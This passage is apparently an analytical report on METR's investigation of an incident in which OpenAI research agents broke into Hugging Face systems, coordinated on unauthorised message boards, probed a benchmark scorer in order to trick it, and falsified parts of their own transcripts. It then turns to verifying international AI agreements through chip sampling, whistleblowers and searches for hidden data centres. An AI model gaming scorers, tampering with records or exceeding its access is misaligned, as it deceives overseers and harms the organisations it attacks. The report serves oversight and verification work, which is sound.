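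The finding that hardly any agent considered alerting a human is more reliable. Sol flagged ten possible cases, of which three to six were real, and none of those agents sent an alert. Even if the sweep found only one such case in ten, about 60 agents would have considered sending an alert, which is still less than 5% of the transcripts. Investigators can also check for actual alerts without Sol by asking OpenAI's staff whether they received any.

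The report's account of motive rests partly on Sol's labels too. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, whereas early coverage said that they wanted to steal answers. Sol labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and gave interest in the scorer as the main motive for around 60% and a search for solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. The investigators say that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that they had no time to inspect the labels carefully.

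Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks, so most had little reason to steal one. This fact is simpler and supports the conclusion better.

The investigators compensated for Sol's weaknesses where they could. They spot-checked its work, traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and changed their prompts when the results were poor. When a related model kept confusing two categories of message, they merged the categories rather than publish a distinction they didn't trust.

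The investigators could have learned more by giving a sample of the transcripts to a model from another developer. OpenAI might not want to send its transcripts to a competitor, but an open-weight model could have run on OpenAI's own computers. Mixing in a few dozen transcripts that people had already judged deceptive would also have shown how often Sol missed deception. Neither check needs many human hours, though both would have taken time from a six-day visit.

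METR judged that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. But three people could have read only a tiny part of the transcripts in six days, so without AI readers they could not have answered most of the seven questions.

### Records that the agents had altered

Some agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, so the recorded results did not match what had happened. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had found each answer. The investigators found no sign that the agents were trying to fool people, but a false record misleads a human investigator just as much as it misleads a scorer.

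The investigators found clear evidence of falsified results in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests.

The investigators could easily have missed the tampering. An earlier sweep for deception had not picked it up, and they discovered examples only in follow-up analysis. They then ran a sweep specifically for tampering, which found the 96. That sweep still missed several cases they knew about, including one by the agent that had started the main message board, so the 96 is better read as a minimum.

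Agents often announced their results on the message board, so investigators can use it to estimate how many cases the sweep missed. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 agents announced a successful test and the sweep had flagged 30 of their transcripts. The sweep's recall would be about 75%, and the estimated total would rise from 96 to 128, or about 10% of the transcripts. This assumes that falsification was no harder to detect among agents that kept quiet than among those that announced their results, which may well be untrue.

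Estimates of how many agents were *interested* in tampering varied much more. The share was 20% under a strict classifier and about 50% under looser criteria that included other ways of interfering with the scorer. In a set of 1,300 transcripts, that means 260 agents or about 650. Neither figure is necessarily wrong, because they measure different things. METR sensibly writes "at least 20%" and gives the other estimate, with the reason for the gap, in a footnote. A headline that gave either number without its criterion would mislead readers.

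It is harder to say whether any agent falsified its transcript on a large scale. Successful tampering might leave no trace, but the investigators argue that it would have taken many intermediate steps, some of which they would expect to have seen. Their argument is reasonable because the agents shared their methods freely. It would be stronger if the sweep had not missed some of the simplest cases, and if the investigators had thoroughly searched the board for messages about larger successes.

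The investigators also found no case in which an agent changed an earlier part of the transcript, but their evidence for this stops on 13 July. OpenAI says that agents compromised more of its infrastructure between then and 19 July, and it copied the message board on 20 July. Agents might therefore have altered the board or the older transcripts during a week that the investigators were not allowed to study. OpenAI had excluded the later intrusion as a separate matter, but it bears directly on whether the evidence from the agreed period is intact.

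The daily log hashes described earlier would reveal changes that agents made afterwards, but not a result that was already false when the system recorded it. To detect a result like that, investigators need a second record that the agent can't reach, such as the victim's own logs. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

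### The withdrawn model

The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either.

There are good security reasons to lock away a model that has just broken into another company, but doing so left the investigators with only the transcripts. Anthropic's researchers had restarted Claude's runs from chosen points and changed what it saw, after which they revised their account of what it believed. The investigators couldn't do the same with the main model, so the findings about its reasoning depend heavily on what it wrote at the time.

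The seventh question, which OpenAI had asked the investigators to add, shows the drawback of this. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Forlini reports that OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. Both figures fit the explanation that impossible tasks led the agents to cheat.

The direct test would be to give the same model only solvable tasks and see how often it still looked for a way to cheat. The test is more important because an explanation that puts part of the blame on somebody else's benchmark is convenient for OpenAI. The investigators could run Sol, but its behaviour might not match the research model's. If OpenAI has kept the encrypted files, it could still let outsiders run the research model on an isolated computer.

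### The dispute over independence

OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, but that was out of scope too.

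In September, Fortune (2026) covered another case, in which OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki and run a message board there. Representative Pat Ryan said that after the Hugging Face attack, he and a colleague had written to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the original words. The published report paraphrases others and marks the paraphrases, so readers can tell which words are the agents' own. According to a statement at the top, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

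Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that inspectors get access to nuclear and aviation systems even though their makers also have intellectual property to protect. She thinks AI companies could give inspectors similar access.

The investigators defend the arrangement on several grounds. They took no payment, although they accepted the free model access. OpenAI twice invited them back when they reported that their data were incomplete, and it gave them transcripts that it said were unredacted. They joined during OpenAI's own inquiry, which they consider very valuable. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, calls the sharing of data and access to staff "an excellent precedent" for similar investigations.

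The investigators also admit that they did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. METR acknowledges that this concern influenced some judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by the substantive conclusions. OpenAI had commented on drafts, and the investigators edited the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

This admission is unusually frank. It suggests that the report's counts and quotations deserve more trust than its emphasis, because readers can't tell where the investigators softened their wording out of concern for future access. A company should not decide which parts of its own incident outsiders may examine. That is mainly a reason to treat the report as an answer to seven narrow questions, and much less a reason to doubt the answers. Several of them are embarrassing for OpenAI, and the investigators pushed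 back on the completeness of the transcripts and got better data.

The investigators' terms in 2026 were somewhat better than on an earlier occasion because they had secured the right to describe those terms from the start. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post to OpenAI for approval.

### What METR wants next time

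METR had published a proposal for investigations like this on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. As The Decoder describes it, independent researchers would lead the investigation of a serious incident, or at least review it in depth. The access they would need goes well beyond what OpenAI granted:

| Access in the proposal | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
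| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Retrain without parts of the data, to see what caused the behaviour | Out of scope |

The last two items matter because transcripts of an attack can show what agents did and what reasons they wrote down, but not why training produced a model that behaves this way. Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers would probably have to use smaller versions, and the results might not hold for the large one. Searching the training data is much more practical. The investigators had used Sol to search 1,300 transcripts, and the same method could estimate how often similar behaviour appeared in training, provided someone first measured the method's recall.

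METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigation was of the narrower kind. In its first two days it produced a draft from data that covered less than a third of the attack, so even a quick investigation needs time to check whether its data are complete.

OpenAI has since allowed a longer look at one of the excluded subjects. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities.

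## Monitoring compliance with agreements on AI

OpenAI decided which days outsiders could investigate and which transcripts they received. A government that signs an agreement on AI could limit inspectors in the same way, unless the agreement gives them a right to more access. Treaty monitors also have to keep searching for years, usually with no known incident to start from, and they risk falsely accusing a state. Nuclear monitors have worked under these conditions for decades, and some of them know roughly how much their automatic searches miss.

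### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so the treaty's organisation in Vienna collects continuous recordings from seismic stations around the world. Software detects signals at each station and groups them by event. The organisation issues the results as automatic event lists, and analysts correct these to produce the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

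Analysts delete many of the events that the software reports. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) explains that the network is sparse, so most stations record nothing from a weak event, and the software can combine unrelated signals from distant stations into an event that never happened. The stations that recorded nothing help to expose these mistakes. If a station near the supposed explosion recorded nothing but one on another continent detected a signal, the signals attributed to the explosion probably have different causes.

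Analysts also add events. According to *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), about 60% of the events in the reviewed bulletin start from an entry in the automatic list known as SEL3. Analysts find the other 40% in other ways, including by searching the recordings from scratch, so a government that relied on the automatic list alone would miss them. The organisation can estimate this share because its analysts search the recordings themselves and don't just check what the software flagged.

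The reviewed bulletin is also incomplete. Researchers have found many more events by comparing the recordings with signals from earlier events nearby, so the automatic list's true recall is probably below 60%. This method needs an earlier nearby event for comparison, so it is less promising for the first test at a new site.

Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth developed NET-VISA, a learned replacement for part of the software. The older program, Global Association, uses rules of thumb to group signals into events. NET-VISA uses a statistical model that includes the chance that a station misses a real signal or reports a false one, and looks for the events that best explain what the stations did and didn't detect. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that NET-VISA reduced missed events by 60%. If the older program missed 40 events in every 100, NET-VISA would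 miss 16. In the organisation's own preliminary tests the reduction was about 40%, which would leave 24. The organisation planned to let its analysts check NET-VISA's results before the software began producing the automatic list.

Neither figure measures how well NET-VISA finds muffled nuclear tests, the events that matter most. A state can muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Most events in the bulletin are natural earthquakes, so a program could greatly improve its overall recall without getting any better at finding a muffled explosion.

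### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. It first defines the violation it wants to detect as the loss of a *significant quantity*, which is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb (8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). The traditional goals are a 90% to 95% chance of detecting such a loss and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. An advisory group proposed these goals in 1977. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that the IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

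Inspectors can work out from such a goal how many items to check. If they check a random share *f* of the containers in a store, and a violator has emptied *d* of them, the chance that they miss every empty one is about (1 − *f*)ᵈ. Setting this equal to the acceptable chance of failure, β, gives the sample size for a store of *N* containers:

*n* ≈ *N* × (1 − β^(1/*d*))

For example, suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium each. A violator would have to empty four containers to take 8 kilograms.

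| Chance of detection | Containers to check |
|---:|---:|
| 20% | about 55 |
| 50% | about 160 |
| 90% | about 440 |

The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise an empty container when they check one. The calculation is useful because everyone can see in advance how strong the evidence from a clean inspection will be. An inspector who checked 55 containers and found nothing wrong has little basis for saying that no plutonium is missing.

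The formula also needs a complete list of containers. In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues describe how inspectors' failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme led the IAEA to look beyond declared facilities. There is no list of undeclared facilities to sample from, so any estimate of the chance of finding one has to rest on assumptions about how someone would build and hide it.

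### The agreements that exist in late 2026

The United States has a voluntary agreement with six AI companies. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. It set no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines that the companies accepted in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

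- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The audits are the closest thing the Accord has to verification, but it sets no deadline for completing them. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with auditors before anyone from outside had read a transcript. The audits' value will depend on what the auditors can test. Checking that a company has a monitoring team is easy, but testing the team with seeded incidents would be more informative.

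The White House's AI task force, which oversees the Accord's deadlines, has also told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But companies can report only the incidents they notice, and Anthropic did not find a January incident until August.

The United States and China have announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The channel could be useful if one government became suspicious of the other, because the suspicious government would know whom to ask. But it would also need a way to check the answer, which neither the dialogue nor the channel provides by itself.

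### Checking declared data centres

Researchers have proposed much stricter arrangements. Most focus on computing power, because training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to count than data or algorithms. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to check both that a state's declared uses of chips are accurately described and allowed, and that it has no undeclared ones. A state could hide undeclared work inside a known data centre or build a secret one.

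Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, sets out one way to do this:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask for the training record that matches each saved copy. They then check that repeating the training would produce that copy.
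4. Governments track new chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Step 3 uses the same kind of sampling as the plutonium store. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and used 5,000 of them for a prohibited training run. Inspectors who examine 59 chips at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 5,000. If the run used only 1,000 chips, they would have to examine about 300 for the same chance, which is still manageable. But as with the containers, sampling can't reveal chips that are missing from the inspectors' list.

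Shavit acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to locate them. The scheme also doesn't cover small training runs. And once someone has trained a prohibited model, they can copy it without detection.

Baker and colleagues describe six approaches that could each eventually provide separate evidence of compliance. The first uses security features inside the chips. Two others use separate devices, one to intercept a sample of the data passing between chips and the other to measure physical signs of activity such as power use. The remaining three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

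Chips that record their own activity would give inspectors the clearest view, but only if the owner can't tamper with them. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. They cite an Intel report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in related security technologies from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers often can't fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

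Separate devices avoid some of these problems, but they are less precise. If a power meter can account for the work of a 100,000-chip data centre only to within 5%, the owner could hide the work of 5,000 chips in the margin of error. That is enough for what Baker and colleagues call large-scale AI development, which uses thousands of chips for several months.

Inspectors could also repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared workload and compare the results. The small rounding differences that make hosted models hard to reproduce would complicate this, but Baker and colleagues think the parties could remove them by fixing which requests the computer processes together and using whole-number arithmetic. They estimate that keeping a month of usage data for later checks would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing it. Privacy is a bigger obstacle. As one option, they suggest that developers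 send inspectors a hash of each piece of data. The inspectors would pick some hashes at random without seeing the data, and the developer would keep only the data that matches them.

A violator will look for the weakest part of the system. If inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre, a state that wants to cheat will build a secret data centre. The system's chance of catching it is therefore about 30%, rather than the average of the two figures.

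### Whistleblowers

Large AI projects involve many people who could report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google DeepMind for Gemini. Those lists probably leave out others who might notice a violation, such as staff who build and maintain data centres.

If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With 20 people, it would be about 18%. These figures are probably too high, because fear of punishment affects everyone on a project at once and a government can choose people it trusts. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of people who need to know.

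Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly meet inspectors in person, so that a government can't easily tell who reported something. Employees could also privately view some of their employer's declarations and say whether the declarations are true. An engineer who worked on a training run might notice that the declaration describes a much smaller one. Financial rewards would encourage people to come forward but could also encourage false allegations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone else can confirm the claim. Payment would then depend partly on how well the rest of the system works, since an honest report about a well-hidden site may be impossible to confirm.

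Collecting reports from whistleblowers doesn't require new chips or sensors, so governments could start soon. These reports can also lead inspectors to places that no machine search has flagged.

### Finding undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that hidden data centres are the hardest part of enforcement. They measure a site's size by how many of Nvidia's H100 chips would provide the same computing power. Satellites can usually find sites with at least 10,000 of these, mainly because of their unusual cooling equipment. Smaller sites look more and more like ordinary buildings:

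| Size in H100s | Power use | Cooling equipment | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 9 to 10 months |

The last column assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A site a tenth of the size that satellites reliably detect could exceed that limit in about a month. The draft would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Groups near that threshold are far too small to find from space, so the draft would rely on chip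 manufacturers' sales records as well as satellite images.

The evidence for the 10,000-chip limit is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from a single image classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that. With a sample that small, a classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The result is a good reason not to rely on satellites for small sites, but it doesn't show that satellites can never find them. Intelligence agencies may also do better than public researchers.

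Power records have similar limits. Data centres use a lot of electricity day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. In the United States alone, the government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. Inspectors also need a utility's cooperation to see its records, and a state hiding a data centre may well own the utility.

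The research group Epoch AI used public information, including permits, company documents and satellite images, to identify large AI data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites it found hold about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so the other 85% are not necessarily hidden. It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

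Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. But the estimate is the difference between two much larger numbers, and they give no margin of error for either. A 5% error in the world total would add or remove a million chips, so the gap could not support an accusation. The figures are more useful for deciding where to look, for instance at distributors that sold chips to buyers nobody can identify.

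Monitoring is harder when a state deliberately hides a site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could in principle train models underwater with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, though only under demanding conditions. Such a project is easiest to detect during construction, because few factories make suitable pressure vessels and ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. Once the site is running, it is much harder to find. Its heat would probably be visible only in very shallow or calm water, although underwater microphones or the boats needed for maintenance might reveal it. Underground sites are easier to maintain and may be easier to detect once built, but a state can disguise their construction as mining.

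How much a negative finding shows depends on when monitoring began. If monitors began tracking cable ships in 2027, their failure to see a suspicious voyage would be no evidence against the existence of a site finished in 2026.

### Twenty-six flags and one violator

Violations are likely to be rare, so even an accurate search will mostly flag innocent sites. Suppose a monitor screens 500 large industrial sites, one of which is a secret data centre. The system has 95% recall and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent sites. On average, it will flag the violator 0.95 times and innocent sites 499 × 0.05 = 24.95 times. The monitor ends up with about 26 flags, and the chance that any particular one is correct is

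0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 24.95) = 3.7%

Five hundred is a realistic number of sites to screen. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, not counting factories and other sites that resemble data centres. The same source estimates 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. At a 5% false alarm rate, screening 20,000 small sites would produce about 1,000 false flags.

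The number of flags provides almost no evidence of whether there is a violator. If all 500 sites were compliant, the system would still flag 25 of them on average, and anything from about 15 to 35 would be unremarkable. If an official announced that AI had identified 26 suspicious sites, the public would learn nothing useful about whether anyone had broken the agreement.

A second source of evidence helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the monitor checks each flagged site against chip sales records, then checks the remaining ones against customs records. Each check correctly confirms 90% of violators and wrongly confirms 5% of innocent sites:

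| Stage | Violators remaining, on average | Innocent sites remaining, on average | Chance that a remaining site is a violator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Screening | 0.95 | 24.95 | 3.7% |
| Sales records | 0.86 | 1.25 | 41% |
| Customs records | 0.77 | 0.06 | 92% |

The checks remove nearly all the false flags, but they also reduce the chance of catching the violator from 95% to 77%.

These results assume that the errors are independent, which will often be untrue. A cryptocurrency mine has large cooling equipment and uses power all day, so checking power records may wrongly confirm many of the sites that the satellite search wrongly flagged. If it confirmed 60% of them, about 15 innocent sites would remain, and the chance that a site flagged by both checks was the violator would be only 5%.

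The calculation also assumes that there is exactly one violator, which a real monitor won't know. If there is only a 10% chance that one of the 500 sites is a violator, the chance after all three checks falls from 92% to 55%. Two people who started with different opinions of a state can therefore see the same evidence and reasonably disagree about whether it has cheated. A monitor can make the disagreement easier to resolve by publishing its recall and false alarm rate, so that each government can apply its own starting estimate.

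### From a flag to an accusation

A flagged site first needs the same kind of blind human review as a flagged video. The monitor should also keep a selection record covering every site it screened, since the state may later claim that the monitor singled it out.

The monitor should next look for a second source without alerting the site's owner. Commercial satellite images and sales records are good choices because neither requires the state's permission. Aircraft can take much more detailed pictures, but a state can refuse to let them into its airspace. If the second source clears a site, the monitor should keep the file open in case new information arrives. In the worked example, sales records would have about a 10% chance of clearing a violator.

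If the suspicion survives, the monitor can ask the state for an explanation. Baker and colleagues recommend a permanent commission of experts from both sides, of the kind that earlier arms control agreements have used to settle misunderstandings. Most questions should have an innocent answer, which may be easy to check. A factory owner, for example, can show electricity bills, photographs and customers' orders. But asking also warns a violator to move the chips, so the monitor should take new images just before it asks and more soon afterwards. Lorries leaving at night would then also be evidence, but only weak evidence, since factories use lorries too.

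Baker and colleagues describe several stronger measures for cases that remain unclear. The monitor could concentrate its inspections, interviews and tests on the suspicious site. It could then ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows, such as letting a person read code that only automated tests had examined. In an emergency, it could demand that the state switch off some of its data centres during the investigation. This would stop a violation at those data centres, but it would be expensive and would not stop one at a secret data centre.

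They also suggest partial penalties, so that a state can't get away with a series of violations that are each slightly ambiguous. This is a reasonable worry, but penalties based on unconfirmed flags would mostly punish innocent states. In the example above, no violation occurred at 25 of the 26 flagged sites. It would be safer to reserve partial penalties for states that have repeatedly failed to answer reasonable questions.

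Refusing an inspection is itself evidence of a violation. Suppose 80% of violators would refuse, along with 10% of innocent owners, who might want to protect military or commercial secrets. If a site had a 41% chance of being a violation, a refusal would raise that chance to about 85%. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could also make refusal a violation of its procedures. The monitor could then report with near certainty that the state had refused an inspection it had promised to allow, without having to claim that the site contained a data centre.

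An inspection can show that a building contains undeclared chips, but not necessarily who is responsible. A company might have hidden the site from its own government, or a customer might have misled a cloud provider. Baker and colleagues propose requiring providers and governments to report violations they discover. A government that reports a site promptly is less likely to have been involved than one that must have known about it and said nothing.

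### Secret sources

The best evidence may come from an intelligence agency that won't reveal its sources or methods. Baker and colleagues observe that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. An international AI monitor would probably need similar help, since it would have no spies and might have few satellites.

Chain of custody is difficult to establish for satellite images because an agency may reduce an image's resolution and remove the time and location to hide what its satellite can do. The altered copy won't match the original's hash, but someone whom both the agency and the monitor trust could compare the two and certify what the agency changed. The agency could also deposit the original's hash with an outside body on the day it takes the picture, as an AI company could do with its logs.

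A summary is even harder to test than an altered copy. In March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that documents describing a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were not authentic. IAEA experts had compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger. They could not have done this if a government had told them only that it had reliable evidence of a deal.

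When sources are secret, the monitor also can't see how a government selected its evidence. An agency might have a hundred images of a building and hand over the three that look most suspicious. It might search a rival's territory thoroughly and hardly look at an ally's. The monitor won't know the recall of either search, so it shouldn't use the tips to compare how well different states comply. Two agencies may also pass on the same informant's story. In the worked example, a second independent source raised the chance of a violation from 3.7% to 41%, but repeating the first source would leave it at 3.7%.

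The simplest approach is to treat a secret tip as a lead and look for evidence that the monitor can show to others. A secret image might show which building to examine, and a commercial satellite could then photograph its cooling equipment. If nothing else supports the tip, the monitor can still use it to justify a question or perhaps an inspection, but an accusation needs evidence that the accused state can examine and answer.

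### Who decides, and how sure they must be

The required level of confidence should depend on what the monitor wants to do. Acting makes sense when the expected harm from ignoring a violator is greater than the expected harm from acting against an innocent state. If *F* is the harm from wrongly acting and *M* is the harm from wrongly doing nothing, the monitor should act when the chance of a violation is above

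*F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

An unnecessary question does little harm. If it is 1/99 as bad as failing to question a violator, a question is justified once the probability of a violation reaches 1%. If an unnecessary inspection is half as bad as failing to inspect a violator, the threshold for an inspection is 33%. A false accusation could destroy the agreement, and if the parties consider it nine times as bad as missing a violation, the threshold for an accusation is 90%. In the worked example, all 26 flagged sites would justify a question, and the sites confirmed by sales records would justify an inspection. A site confirmed by all three sources would just pass the threshold for an accusation, but only if the monitor already knew that one of the 500 sites was a violator.

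Nobody can measure these harms precisely, and governments will disagree about them. The formula is still useful because it makes governments discuss the thresholds before they know who the suspect is.

Older agreements divide the decisions between several bodies. The test-ban organisation provides data, but its member states judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion. Under the treaty, a state can base a request for an inspection on the organisation's recordings, its own technical intelligence or both. At least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must approve the request, and the council must decide within 96 hours. The treaty has not entered into force, so no state has used this procedure. The IAEA investigates compliance, but it mostly leaves enforcement to governments, chiefly by reporting cases to the UN Security Council.

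Separating these jobs protects the technical staff from some of the political pressure, because they can report a 41% chance that a site violates the agreement without having to decide whether to impose sanctions. But a vote doesn't set a standard of proof, so governments may approve an inspection for different reasons, and a state with enough allies on the council can block one despite strong evidence. An agreement on AI could reduce this problem by requiring the technical staff to publish their assessment before the vote, including the error rates of any automated search and the innocent explanations they considered.

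The Accord leaves much of this work to the companies. Each hires its own auditor, and a committee of its own board is to review its compliance. If an auditor and a company disagree about whether a control works, somebody will have to decide who is right. The companies would do well to agree on who that is and how much evidence is enough before the audits begin, because a company that has failed an audit will have a stake in the answer.
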